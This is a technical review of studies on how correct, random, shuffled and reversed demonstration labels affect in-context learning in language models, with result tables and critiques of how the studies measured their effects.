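| Dataset | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Random labels | All labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
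| Financial Phrasebank | 29.6 | 71.0 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| TREC (types of question) | 21.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 17.9 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 52.7 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 44.6 |
| Medical question pairs (same meaning?) | 49.5 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 44.9 |
| Hate speech | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 14.0 |

On film reviews, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by 37 points, to well below its score without demonstrations. On RTE and the medical questions, they lowered it by less than 3 points, but correct demonstrations had hardly helped there either. The average drop over all these tasks would partly measure how many of them GPT-J could do in the first place. More generally, the paper found that models usually did little better than guessing where label correctness had little effect.

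Results also varied between models. On the same film reviews, random labels cost GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, only 3 points.

The slope described earlier, which relates accuracy to the percentage of correct labels, averaged as much as 0.309 over the 17 datasets. At that slope, accuracy is about 31 points higher with all labels correct than with all labels wrong. Describing the task more fully in the prompt, calibrating the scores, and using channel scoring each reduced the slope. Adding demonstrations and using larger models, up to about 6 billion parameters, each increased it.

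A second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, compares the loss from random labels with the gain from correct ones:

ratio = (correct labels − random labels) / (correct labels − no demonstrations).

For GPT-J on TREC, this fraction is (49.2 − 28.1) / (49.2 − 21.6) = 0.76, so random labels removed about three quarters of what the demonstrations had added. The fraction is a better way to judge a drop than its raw size, because a loss of 3 points is minor if demonstrations add 30 points but wipes out the benefit if they add 3.

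The ratio does not work well on every dataset. On the film reviews it would be about 2.5, but the paper limits it to between 0 and 1, which hides the harm that random labels did. In the hate-speech results above, correct demonstrations lowered accuracy, so the denominator is negative and the limit sets the ratio to 0, even though this dataset shows the largest difference between correct and wrong labels in the table.

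Hate speech was also the paper's opening example of how much labels matter, and it is a poor one. A model can score 89.5% on this dataset by always giving the more common label, which is apparently what GPT-J did without demonstrations. With correct labels in the demonstrations, it scored below 89.5%, and its macro-F1 was 47.9, barely above the 47.2 it would get by always giving the common label. Making every label wrong also removes the common label from most of the demonstrations, so a model that simply copied the most frequent label in its prompt would show much the same collapse.

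The paper also tested shuffled labels, which keep the original label counts, so we can estimate from its results how much label frequency matters overall. GPT-J lost an average of 18.7 points with uniformly random labels and 5.5 with shuffled ones, leaving out one of its 17 rows, which duplicates another. For GPT-NeoX, the losses were 15.7 and 7.2 points. Label frequency doesn't explain the whole difference, because shuffling also leaves more labels correct when one class is much more common. Still, the losses with uniformly random labels clearly overstate how much the pairing of inputs and labels matters.

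The cleanest evidence comes from a test on datasets where one class dominates, using equal numbers of demonstrations from each class. The average slope was 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, so correct pairing still made a difference of roughly 31 and 19 points, respectively, between the two extremes of label correctness.

### Measuring the change in probability

Kossen and colleagues randomised the labels and measured log-likelihood as well as accuracy. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, using every number of demonstrations that fitted into the model's input, and averaged the results over 500 randomly drawn sets of demonstrations. The random labels kept each label's usual frequency on average.

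This table gives the loss of log-likelihood, in nats, at the largest number of demonstrations for some of the models and tasks:

| Model | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News (four topics) | MQP (medical questions) | MRPC (paraphrases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

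A loss of 0.51 nats multiplies the typical probability of the correct label by about 0.60, for example lowering it from 0.95 to 0.57. A loss of 0.04 multiplies it by 0.96. LLaMA-2-70B did worse with random labels on all nine tasks, but anyone who tested only MRPC could reasonably have called the effect small.

Among the Falcon models, only the 40-billion-parameter version lost much accuracy on film reviews, although log-likelihood worsened for all of them. The LLaMA models lost accuracy more often, sometimes falling almost to chance. Small Falcon models even improved at first with more randomly labelled demonstrations, presumably because these helped them recognise the task, but they still did worse than with correct labels.

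If the labels in a prompt are unrelated to the texts, a model that learns well from the examples should become less certain about the next label. Its log-likelihood can therefore fall even if it still tells praise from complaint as well as before. The drop is good evidence that the model uses the pairing of texts and labels, because detecting that they are unrelated requires comparing them.

### The same test on newer models

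Few researchers have repeated the random-label experiment on recent models. The closest replication is by Wang and colleagues, who in 2025 used the 16 classification datasets from Min and colleagues' study. Their models had only about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the results say little about today's largest models. They shuffled the labels instead of drawing them uniformly. With 16 demonstrations, the average macro-F1 scores were:

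| Model | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Shuffled labels | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.8 | 48.6 | 38.3 | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.7 | 38.1 | 30.8 | 30% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 28.7 | 37.9 | 28.4 | None |

The drops of 7 to 10 points are larger than any of the average drops in the 2022 study, and they remove most or all of the benefit of demonstrations. With every label wrong, Llama and Gemma scored lower than with no demonstrations, which again contradicts the earlier result.

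Wang and colleagues also tested 17 tasks with many possible answers, such as naming a country's capital. Min and colleagues had thought that correct answers might be unnecessary in open-ended tasks as long as the prompt showed the right kind of answer. Shuffling the answers among the demonstrations tests this fairly directly, because the prompt still shows capitals even when they are matched with the wrong countries. With shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell from 68.0 to 7.5, far below the 24.8 it scored without demonstrations.

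However, the same model scored 60.7 when half the answers were correct. Shuffling 16 capitals leaves almost every country with the wrong capital, whereas random labels in a two-class task leave about half the examples correct. The number of correct examples probably explains the difference in scores more than the type of task does.

One experiment in a 2026 paper by Liu suggests that random labels can hurt accuracy considerably, although the paper opens by repeating that they barely hurt. Three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had to choose among four animals. They scored 78–92% with balanced, correct labels and 45–73% with random ones. Pythia-1B fell from 78% to 46%, while Llama-3.2-1B lost only 5 points.

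*Learn to Select* (2025) concludes from tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that correct labels can matter substantially, but its results are less directly comparable because it used reversed and arbitrary labels. Unlike random labels, these still follow a consistent rule within each prompt.

### Why the studies disagreed

Kossen and colleagues offer four reasons why Min and colleagues found that random labels had so little effect. Min's team did not measure probabilities, mostly used 16 demonstrations, and tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. Performance on some tasks may also have been close to guessing. The other experiments make it possible to check how much each reason explains.

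The choice of score clearly matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reports both accuracy and macro-F1, the score used in the 2022 study, and 14 of its usable GPT-J datasets also appear in that study. On these, uniform random labels lowered accuracy by an average of 17 points and macro-F1 by 10. Even the 10-point drop is twice the largest average drop that Min and colleagues reported.

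The evidence on the number of demonstrations is mixed. Kossen and colleagues found that the effect of random labels grew as they added demonstrations. In Wang and colleagues' results, the effect rose overall but unevenly. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 5.4 points with 4 demonstrations, 3.5 with 8, 10.3 with 16 and 8.5 with 32, which shows that 16 demonstrations can be enough for a large effect.

A model doesn't have to be large for the labels to matter, either. The three models in the table above are far smaller than GPT-3. In Kossen and colleagues' results, the 7- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models lost similar amounts on film reviews (0.42 and 0.51 nats) and the same amount on financial news. They differed much more on medical questions (0.03 and 0.29 nats), where smaller models struggled to beat guessing. Much of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from larger models being able to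 do more of the tasks.

That makes poor performance on the tasks the most convincing of the four reasons, especially since Min and colleagues reported the problem themselves. Channel scoring belongs on the list too, because it reduced the effect of wrong labels in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, and Min and colleagues used it for classification when they varied the share of correct labels. It may have this effect because the score depends on the probability of every word in the query text, and ordinary language determines most of those probabilities whatever the demonstrations contain.

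### How much of the claim survives

The finding that demonstrations can help without correct labels has held up, at least for some models and tasks. The finding that the label words and the layout matter has also held up, and Liu's experiments with a single shared label strongly support the importance of the label words. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, from November 2026, states that randomising labels "sometimes has limited effects", which fairly describes the evidence. The stronger claim that correct labels barely matter does not hold for language models in general.

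Min and colleagues also suggested that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the relation between texts and labels. Kossen and colleagues found a direct counterexample when models learned to tell apart the two writers of their private messages. The later results fit much better with a narrower claim that Min and colleagues had made in a reply to reviewers, that random labels would work only if the model had already learned something about the relation in training.

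Even if random labels had not lowered accuracy at all, that would not have shown that models ignore the pairing of inputs and labels. In Gao and Gao's measurements of Qwen3-4B, the demonstrations contributed 2.87 nats to the correct label's margin and word meaning contributed 2.52. If random labels cancelled the first part and left the second alone, the correct label would still lead by 2.52 nats, or odds of about 12:1. A typical answer would stay the same even though more than half of the margin had disappeared, and the log-likelihood would fall by only about 0.07 nats.

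Min and colleagues' results suggested that someone with unlabelled texts and no time to label them could add labels at random and use the texts as demonstrations anyway. This may still work better than giving no demonstrations. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 4.5 points better, though correct labels added another 10 points. But GPT-J would have classified film reviews much better with no demonstrations than with randomly labelled ones.

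## When models follow reversed labels

In 2023, the first large experiment with reversed labels suggested that only very large models follow them. Later experiments found that models with a few billion parameters also follow them, at least part of the time. How often a model follows reversed labels also depends on its training, the number of demonstrations and the task.

### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues ran their reversed-label test on 18 models from five families, using six tasks with two classes each. They tested 100 items from each dataset, and each item's prompt had its own set of demonstrations, 16 per class.

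OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with natural labels and 22.5% with every label reversed, counting the original labels as correct. If it had always followed the reversed labels, it would have scored about 9.7%, so 22.5% is consistent with following them on about 84% of items. OpenAI's older GPT-3 models fell to about 50% but not clearly below it. The smaller models in the other families changed little and often stayed above chance.

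Wei and colleagues concluded that following reversed labels is an emergent ability, one that small models lack and that appears as models get larger. The GPT-3 results fit this conclusion only because they counted the largest GPT-3 model, davinci, as small. Davinci has about 175 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the middle-sized model in Google's PaLM family, but they called it small because it behaved like the small models. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, so its better result could come from different training rather than greater size.

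Davinci also did no better than guessing on two of the tasks when the labels were natural. Reversing the labels could hardly lower its accuracy on those tasks, however it used the demonstrations.

PaLM gives a fairer comparison of model sizes because its three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had the same training data and procedure. Larger versions followed reversed labels more, and the lowest average accuracy was 31%. Size had a smaller effect than it did among the InstructGPT models, the family that includes text-davinci-002.

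The same researchers also replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar". Small models lost more accuracy than large ones, and some tasks seemed to need a large model. For example, with eight demonstrations per class, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B performed close to chance when judging whether one sentence follows from another, while PaLM-540B did much better.

Results from text-curie-001, one of the smaller InstructGPT models, show why it is useful to run both tests. The model labelled 94% of film reviews correctly with "Foo" and "Bar", but its score for following reversed labels was 74 points lower. It could learn a new rule from 32 reviews, so its prior preference probably kept it from following the reversed one.

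The smallest models also generalized less well from demonstrations labeled "Foo" and "Bar". When the demonstrations came from one collection of film reviews and the queries from another, text-ada-001's accuracy fell from 80% to 54%, and text-babbage-001's from 91% to 63%. Text-curie-001 lost only 4 points, and text-davinci-001 lost none.

A test with numbers instead of sentences gives another reason to doubt that size alone explains these results. The prompt contained lists of numbers, each labelled "Foo" or "Bar" according to whether a weighted sum of its numbers exceeded a hidden threshold, and the model had to label a new list. On lists of 16 numbers, the largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat guessing by 19 points, while the smaller ones beat it by no more than 9. But all three PaLM models did about equally well on lists of up to eight numbers.

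### Smaller models that follow reversed labels

Kossen and colleagues tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, giving each model as many reversed demonstrations as its input could hold. The models followed the reversed labels significantly more often than chance, including on tasks where 7-billion-parameter models had a strong prior preference. The researchers say this contradicts the claim that small models do not change their predictions.

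However, the models remained less certain than they were with natural labels. The table gives the increase in entropy caused by reversing the labels, in nats, for the three LLaMA-2 models at the largest number of demonstrations:

| Model | Film reviews | Subjective or objective sentences | Financial news | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
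| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With two labels, entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats, so an increase of 0.52 on film reviews is close to the largest possible. The 70-billion-parameter model shows a much smaller increase on film reviews but a larger one on news topics. Part of the larger increase could be because the model was more certain with natural labels, which left its entropy more room to rise. Either way, a larger model does not adopt every reversed mapping equally well.

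Gao and Gao (2026) measured four Qwen3 models, and their results show how the effect of size can look like a threshold. The odds in favour of the label supported by the reversed demonstrations rose with each increase in model size, from about 0.97:1 to 1.2:1, 1.4:1 and 2.9:1. Gao and Gao had predicted a negative margin for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it was close to zero.

The larger models followed reversed labels more, even though they had stronger prior preferences, because the influence of the demonstrations (*R*) grew faster with model size than the influence of word meaning (*P*).

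Counting answers can make this change look more sudden than it is. Suppose the margins of individual queries are normally distributed around each model's average, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The four models would follow the reversed labels on about 49%, 56%, 64% and 85% of queries. Someone who tested only the smallest and largest models would see one near chance and another that usually follows its demonstrations, and might conclude that the ability appears somewhere in between.

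The margins with "foo" and "bar" also rose with model size, from 0.32 nats in the smallest model to 0.87, 1.62 and 2.43 in the larger ones. This supports the 2023 finding that larger models are better at learning arbitrary labels, although that experiment would have led us to expect very little such learning at these sizes.

### Eight models that were said to fail

Krishna Kumar reached a more pessimistic conclusion in November 2025 after testing eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Kumar asked whether a short prompt can override the meaning of label words in such models and answered "decisively no", mainly because the "semantic override rate" was zero in every condition.

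As explained earlier, that rate would be zero for any model. The paper's abstract instead describes the measure as correctness under the flipped meaning of the labels. By that definition, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct would have scored 52.6% on film reviews with eight demonstrations.

The accuracy scores are more informative. The next table shows all eight models on the same film reviews, with the original labels counted as correct. The last column estimates how often each model followed the reversed labels, using the same method as for text-davinci-002. If *a* is accuracy with eight natural demonstrations and *r* is accuracy with eight reversed ones, the estimate is

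(*a* − *r*) / (2*a* − 100%).

It is 0% for a model whose accuracy doesn't change and 100% for one that reverses all its answers.

| Model | 8 natural | 1 reversed | 2 reversed | 4 reversed | 8 reversed | Estimated share that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 53% |
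| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-trained | 90.7 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 | 43% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 91.8 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-trained | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 35% |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-trained | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 25% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-trained | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 11% |

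The base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell well below 50%, which meets the 2023 standard for overriding a prior preference. Model size doesn't explain the order of the models in the table. The 3-billion-parameter Llama followed reversed labels more often than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma followed them less often than the 1-billion-parameter Gemma.

The reversed labels also conflicted with an explicit instruction to these models, because every prompt still asked for the review's sentiment as POS or NEG. Wei and colleagues marked each text only with "Input" and each label with "Output", so their prompts did not ask for the ordinary task. The wording could explain some of the difference between the two studies, and so could the number of demonstrations, which was 32 in the earlier test and at most 8 in the later one.

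In the 2023 experiment, the GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to chance, while some models from other families fell well below it. Krishna Kumar also cites the experiment as showing that GPT-3 can eventually reverse its labels, but the results don't show that.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training on tasks written as instructions. It usually pairs tasks with meaningful answers, so it could make models more likely to read label words in their ordinary sense. It could also make models better at using the examples in their prompts.

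Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, and found some evidence that instruction tuning makes models both better at learning labels from examples and more reliant on what they learned in training. When the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM-8B, nearly matching PaLM-62B. But when all labels were reversed, PaLM's average accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model's fell below guessing level, as it would have if the model had mostly followed the reversed labels.

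The improvement with "Foo" and "Bar" varied between tasks. Flan-PaLM-8B was 28 points better than PaLM-8B on film reviews and 23 points worse at separating subjective from objective sentences. With one example per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to zero on most datasets, possibly because it produced words other than "Foo" and "Bar".

Text-davinci-002, which often followed reversed labels, also belongs to an instruction-tuned family. Wei and colleagues did not compare that family with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether the two had the same base models. Their results therefore don't show that every kind of instruction tuning makes models less likely to follow reversed labels.

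Krishna Kumar more recently compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. With eight reversed demonstrations, the base version was less accurate on the original labels in six of eight datasets. The largest difference was on hate speech, where the base version scored 34.6% and the instruction-trained version 53.7%. This mostly agrees with the PaLM result.

In Gao and Gao's measurements, instruction training hardly changed Qwen3-4B's average margin for the reversed label, so this model does not show the same pattern. In the Falcon models that Kossen and colleagues tested, reversing film-review labels raised uncertainty more in the instruction-tuned versions, by 0.37 nats against 0.28 for the smaller model and 0.48 against 0.39 for the larger one. On news topics, though, the increase for the smaller model was lower in the instruction-tuned version, at 0.22 nats against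 0.52.

The content of further training seems to affect how well models follow reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models further on tasks with arbitrary labels, so that the label words no longer hinted at the answer. These models followed reversed labels much better than instruction-tuned models did, and on average at least about as well as models with neither kind of further training. The training data included no reversed labels, so the models had not been trained on the test itself.

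### Adding more demonstrations

In Krishna Kumar's film-review results, increasing the number of reversed demonstrations from two to four lowered accuracy by an average of 8.7 points across the eight models, and increasing it to eight lowered accuracy by a further 14.3 points. The effect was still growing when the experiment stopped, so these results are weak evidence about what the same models would do with 16 or 32 demonstrations.

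Truncation may also have affected the results on IMDB, where reviews are much longer. The experiment kept only the last 2,048 tokens of each prompt. Eight full reviews can easily exceed this limit, in which case the model would not see the instruction or some of the demonstrations. That might explain why Mistral-7B's accuracy with natural labels fell from 90.9% with four demonstrations to 76.0% with eight. Its score of 37.0% with eight reversed demonstrations is therefore hard to interpret.

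Kossen and colleagues tested every prompt length their models could accept, to avoid stopping too early. The models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than natural ones, and reversed labels more slowly still. With reversed labels, accuracy levelled off above chance, but entropy levelled off at a higher value than with natural labels. The researchers concluded that more demonstrations would probably not close the gap, and that what a model learns in training has a lasting effect on its predictions.

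This is evidence that the models' uncertainty persisted, but not that they stopped choosing the reversed labels. A model could follow every reversed demonstration and still be less certain because the labels also have an ordinary meaning. The curves stop at the input limits of 2023 models, so we can't tell from a plateau over that range what happens with hundreds more demonstrations.

Agarwal and colleagues were more optimistic in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, a 2024 study that mainly used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They found that hundreds of examples could override preferences from training when a few could not. Krishna Kumar cites the same paper as evidence that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of examples. But Gemini 1.5 Pro is a large model, so its success is little guide to how models with a few billion parameters behave, and it is not evidence that they fail.

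A prompt can also state the new rule in words. Kossen and colleagues tried telling the model about the reversal, which helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as the number of demonstrations grew. Stating the rule may be most useful when there are too few demonstrations to make it clear.

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. In one task, models had to decide whether a series of movements ends where it began, but the yes and no answers were reversed. Gemma-2 models did very badly when they saw examples only in the prompt and much better after fine-tuning on them. Adding a warning that all the answers were reversed improved the fine-tuned models further.

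In that experiment, the same warning appeared during fine-tuning and in the test, so the models had practised using it. The comparison is useful to someone who needs a model to apply an unusual rule and can retrain it. It doesn't show how well the models would have followed the warning before fine-tuning.

### Why the task matters

In the 2023 experiment, the dataset for telling subjective from objective sentences produced a very different result from the others. Reversing its labels lowered the accuracy of every model, including the small ones, and Wei and colleagues could not explain why.

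Models may follow the reversed labels here because they have only a weak preference for which sentences to call "subjective" and which "objective". The task contrasts opinions about films with descriptions of their plots, which is less familiar than praise and complaint. A weak preference would be easier to override, even for a model that learns little from its demonstrations. The LLaMA-2 results fit this explanation, since reversing these labels raised entropy by at most 0.10 nats, compared with 0.40 or more for financial news.

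Tasks with several labels are harder to judge from accuracy alone. With eight reversed demonstrations, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored as follows on two of Krishna Kumar's datasets:

| Dataset | Natural accuracy | Original label after reversal | Label supported by the demonstrations | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (relation between two sentences, 3 labels) | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| AG News (news topics, 4 labels) | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% | 35.3% |

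On the news task, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 43.9%, but the model chose the label supported by the demonstrations less often than random guessing would have. Most of the additional errors were other wrong answers. Someone who saw only the drop in accuracy could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was following the demonstrations.

The prompts may not have shown enough of the new mapping. The experimenter drew eight demonstrations independently at random from four equally common topics, so each prompt had about a 38% chance of leaving out at least one topic. If a prompt had no sports articles, the model would have to work out their new label by elimination. Including at least two demonstrations of every topic would make the test fairer.

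Reversed demonstrations can improve a model's accuracy on the ordinary task. When LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, it scored 40.6% without demonstrations, 78.4% with natural ones and 71.6% with reversed ones. Reversal therefore seems to help compared with no demonstrations, but to harm compared with natural ones. The model probably learned from the reversed examples what kind of comparison to make, but kept using the labels in their usual sense.

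A score below 50% on a two-class task also needs a check for label bias. Gemma-3-1B scored 35.9% on hate speech with eight reversed demonstrations, but it scored only 30.2% with none, so a bias towards one label, rather than the model overriding its prior preference, could explain part of the low score. The 37-point drop from its score of 73.0% with eight natural demonstrations is better evidence that the labels had an effect.

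### Models without a standard transformer design

Nearly all the models discussed so far are transformers. When a transformer processes a token, its attention layers can use every earlier token in the prompt, including the labels. A state-space model instead processes the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, which might make a new mapping from inputs to labels harder to retain. Hybrid models combine the two designs.

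Wang and colleagues compared seven models of these three kinds in 2025, all with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They consistently replaced each correct answer with an incorrect one, both in the demonstrations and in the test, across 16 classification datasets. A high score with reversed labels therefore means that a model followed them. The scores are average macro-F1:

| Model | Type | Natural, no demonstrations | Reversed, no demonstrations | Natural, 32 demonstrations | Reversed, 32 demonstrations |
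|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Transformer | 33.8 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Transformer | 27.7 | 38.5 | 38.8 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Transformer | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| Hymba-1.5B | Hybrid | 32.9 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 42.9 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | Hybrid | 34.5 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 41.6 |
| Mamba-1.4B | State-space | 34.6 | 35.2 | 36.6 | 42.6 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | State-space | 34.1 | 35.8 | 34.9 | 41.3 |

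All seven models improved on the reversed labels, by 5.5 to 9.2 points. Wang and colleagues report that models with attention improved most, but their range of gains overlaps with that of the models without it. Mamba-1.4B, which has no attention layers, gained 7.4 points, slightly more than Qwen2.5-1.5B. On this evidence, attention is not necessary for learning a reversed mapping.

The scores without demonstrations make it doubtful that the models had much of a prior preference to overcome. A model that preferred the natural labels should have scored higher with them than with the reversed ones, but six of the seven scored lower. With 32 demonstrations, six of the seven models did better with reversed labels than with natural ones.

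The overall averages can't explain this strange result. The models may have been biased towards label words that happened to be correct more often after the reversal. Results for each dataset, with the labels rotated in more than one way, could test this. Until then, the experiment is better evidence that these designs can learn a mapping from the prompt than that they can abandon one they learned in training.

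### When the model has to write the rule

An experimenter can ask a model to describe what distinguishes two groups of examples, rather than ask for a label directly, and then use that description to classify new items. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, did this mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks included recognising funny posts, genuine hotel reviews and chest X-rays that show pneumonia. The researchers gave GPT-4o 30 examples, and it wrote five descriptions, which they call hypotheses.

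With correctly labelled examples, using the hypotheses to classify new items gave an average accuracy of 62.7%. Reversing all the labels lowered this to 60.0%. If the model had written equally good descriptions of the reversed groups, accuracy would have fallen to about 37%, so the reversal produced about a tenth of the possible change. In most tasks, accuracy stayed within 3 points of the result without any examples. The exception was genuine hotel reviews, where accuracy fell by about 4.5 points.

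However, the examples had contributed little. Without them, the average accuracy was 62.1%, almost the same as with correct labels. This resembles the weak tasks in the random-label experiments, where wrong labels could lower a model's accuracy only slightly. The prompt also described the task, so GPT-4o could write a plausible account of funny posts without using the examples.

The researchers also report the accuracy of the best of the five hypotheses. This is a poor measure of whether the model followed the reversal, because choosing the hypothesis with the highest accuracy on the original labels favours hypotheses that don't follow the reversed labels. The average accuracy of all five doesn't have this problem.

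Reversing the labels sometimes changed many individual predictions while accuracy changed much less. When Liu and colleagues used the hypotheses together, the reversal changed nearly half of the predictions on hotel reviews but few on the other four tasks. They counted correct predictions that became wrong separately from wrong ones that became correct, because the two partly cancel out in the overall accuracy.

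In a smaller test, the researchers gave GPT-4o six examples labelled positive and asked it to describe positive sentiment and name the examples that supported its description. They replaced up to five of the examples with negative ones but kept the positive labels. Even with five replaced, the model avoided citing the mislabelled examples and cited on average about one positive example, the only one left. It apparently used the ordinary meaning of "positive" to decide which examples to trust.

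### Frontier and reasoning models

None of the experiments described here used a 2026 frontier model, and the 2023 results can't predict how large a current model must be to follow reversed labels. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer have since followed reversed labels more than half the time in some tests, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Results may also differ between model families of the same size.

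The test needs some changes for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Such a model might write that the labels look reversed, then either follow them or treat them as a mistake and correct them, so it helps to record that comment as well as the final label. The label's probability also depends on the steps the model has just written, so a margin measured after one set of steps may not be typical. Sampling several complete answers to each prompt would show how much the result varies.

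## Separating demonstrations from written definitions

Many real prompts contain instructions or category definitions as well as examples. A model that keeps the original labels after a swap may be following those instructions or definitions rather than what it learned in training. Mishra and colleagues dealt with this by changing the definitions and the demonstration labels separately. Their design is worth copying, although some of the study's scores are easy to misread.

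### The codebooks and the prompts

The definitions come from codebooks, in which social scientists set out their categories and the rules for applying them. Two codebooks can define the same word differently. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest", which includes rallies in support of a person in one project and excludes them in another. They also prepared the three collections of texts that Mishra and colleagues used:

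| Dataset | Texts | Median length | Categories in the data | Demonstrations per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | US news articles about protests | 444 words | 5 | 10 |
| BFRS | Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 27 words | 12 | 20 |
| Manifesto | Sentences from party manifestos | 17 words | 49 | 8 |

The main models were Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, both instruction-trained. They generated each answer by always choosing the most probable next token, so sampling noise can't explain a changed answer. For each query, the researchers retrieved the most similar training texts as demonstrations and kept them in the same order when they changed the labels. They used a development set to choose the number of demonstrations, then tested on separate texts.

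The main score is weighted F1. The two shares that F1 combines for each category are called precision (how many uses of the label are correct) and recall (how many of the category's texts the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) reports that a Llama model had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46 on the BFRS category for government attacks on civilians. Its F1 is 0.60, slightly below the ordinary average of the two, because F1 falls closer to the lower score. Weighted F1, unlike macro-F1, weights each category's F1 by the number of texts in that category.

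The choice between weighted F1 and macro-F1 can reverse a result. On the CCC development set, adding demonstrations to the codebook raised Mistral's weighted F1 from 0.639 to 0.691 but lowered its macro-F1 from 0.382 to 0.343. Retrieval seldom found examples of rare categories. Only 12% of the texts in the "demonstration" category (street demonstrations) had an example of that category in their prompt.

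### Swapping two labels

In the simplest test, the researchers swapped two common labels on the retrieved demonstrations: PROTEST and RALLY in CCC, ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM in BFRS, and support for welfare and support for environmental protection in Manifesto. The paper's appendix gives the switch rate, which is the share of texts that moved to the other label, out of those the model had put in either category before the swap:

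| Model and prompt | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, swapped demonstrations only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, swapped demonstrations and original codebook | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, swapped demonstrations only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, swapped demonstrations and original codebook | 9% | 20% | 79% |

Llama followed the swapped demonstrations more often than Mistral did on all three datasets when the prompt had no codebook, but less often than Mistral on two of them when the codebook was included. An experimenter who left the codebook in the prompt might conclude that Llama nearly ignores its demonstrations on Manifesto, even though it follows them 71% of the time without the codebook.

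The codebook made much less difference on BFRS, where Llama's switch rate fell from 89% to 79%. The definitions may not fully explain any of these falls, because the codebook prompt also lists the valid labels and the other prompt doesn't.

### Crossing definitions with demonstrations

The fuller design also reassigns the definitions. In the main version, the same two labels trade places and everything else stays as it was. These are the test scores on BFRS:

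| Condition | Definitions | Demonstration labels | Mapping counted as correct | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | Original | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Demo conflict | Original | Reassigned | Original | 0.455 | 0.430 |
| Reassigned demos | None | Reassigned | Original | 0.407 | 0.402 |
| Reassigned definitions | Reassigned | No demonstrations | Reassigned | 0.245 | 0.562 |
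| Definition conflict | Reassigned | Original | Reassigned | 0.370 | 0.392 |
| Aligned | Reassigned | Reassigned | Reassigned | 0.739 | 0.793 |

Two pairs of conditions differ only in their demonstration labels. Mistral's score rises from 0.370 under "definition conflict" to 0.739 under "aligned", and falls from 0.774 under "original" to 0.455 under "demo conflict".

To isolate the effect of the definitions, one has to compare "demo conflict" with "aligned", which use the same demonstrations. But the table scores these two conditions against different mappings, so the difference between 0.455 and 0.739 does not measure that effect. Scoring every condition against both mappings would solve this.

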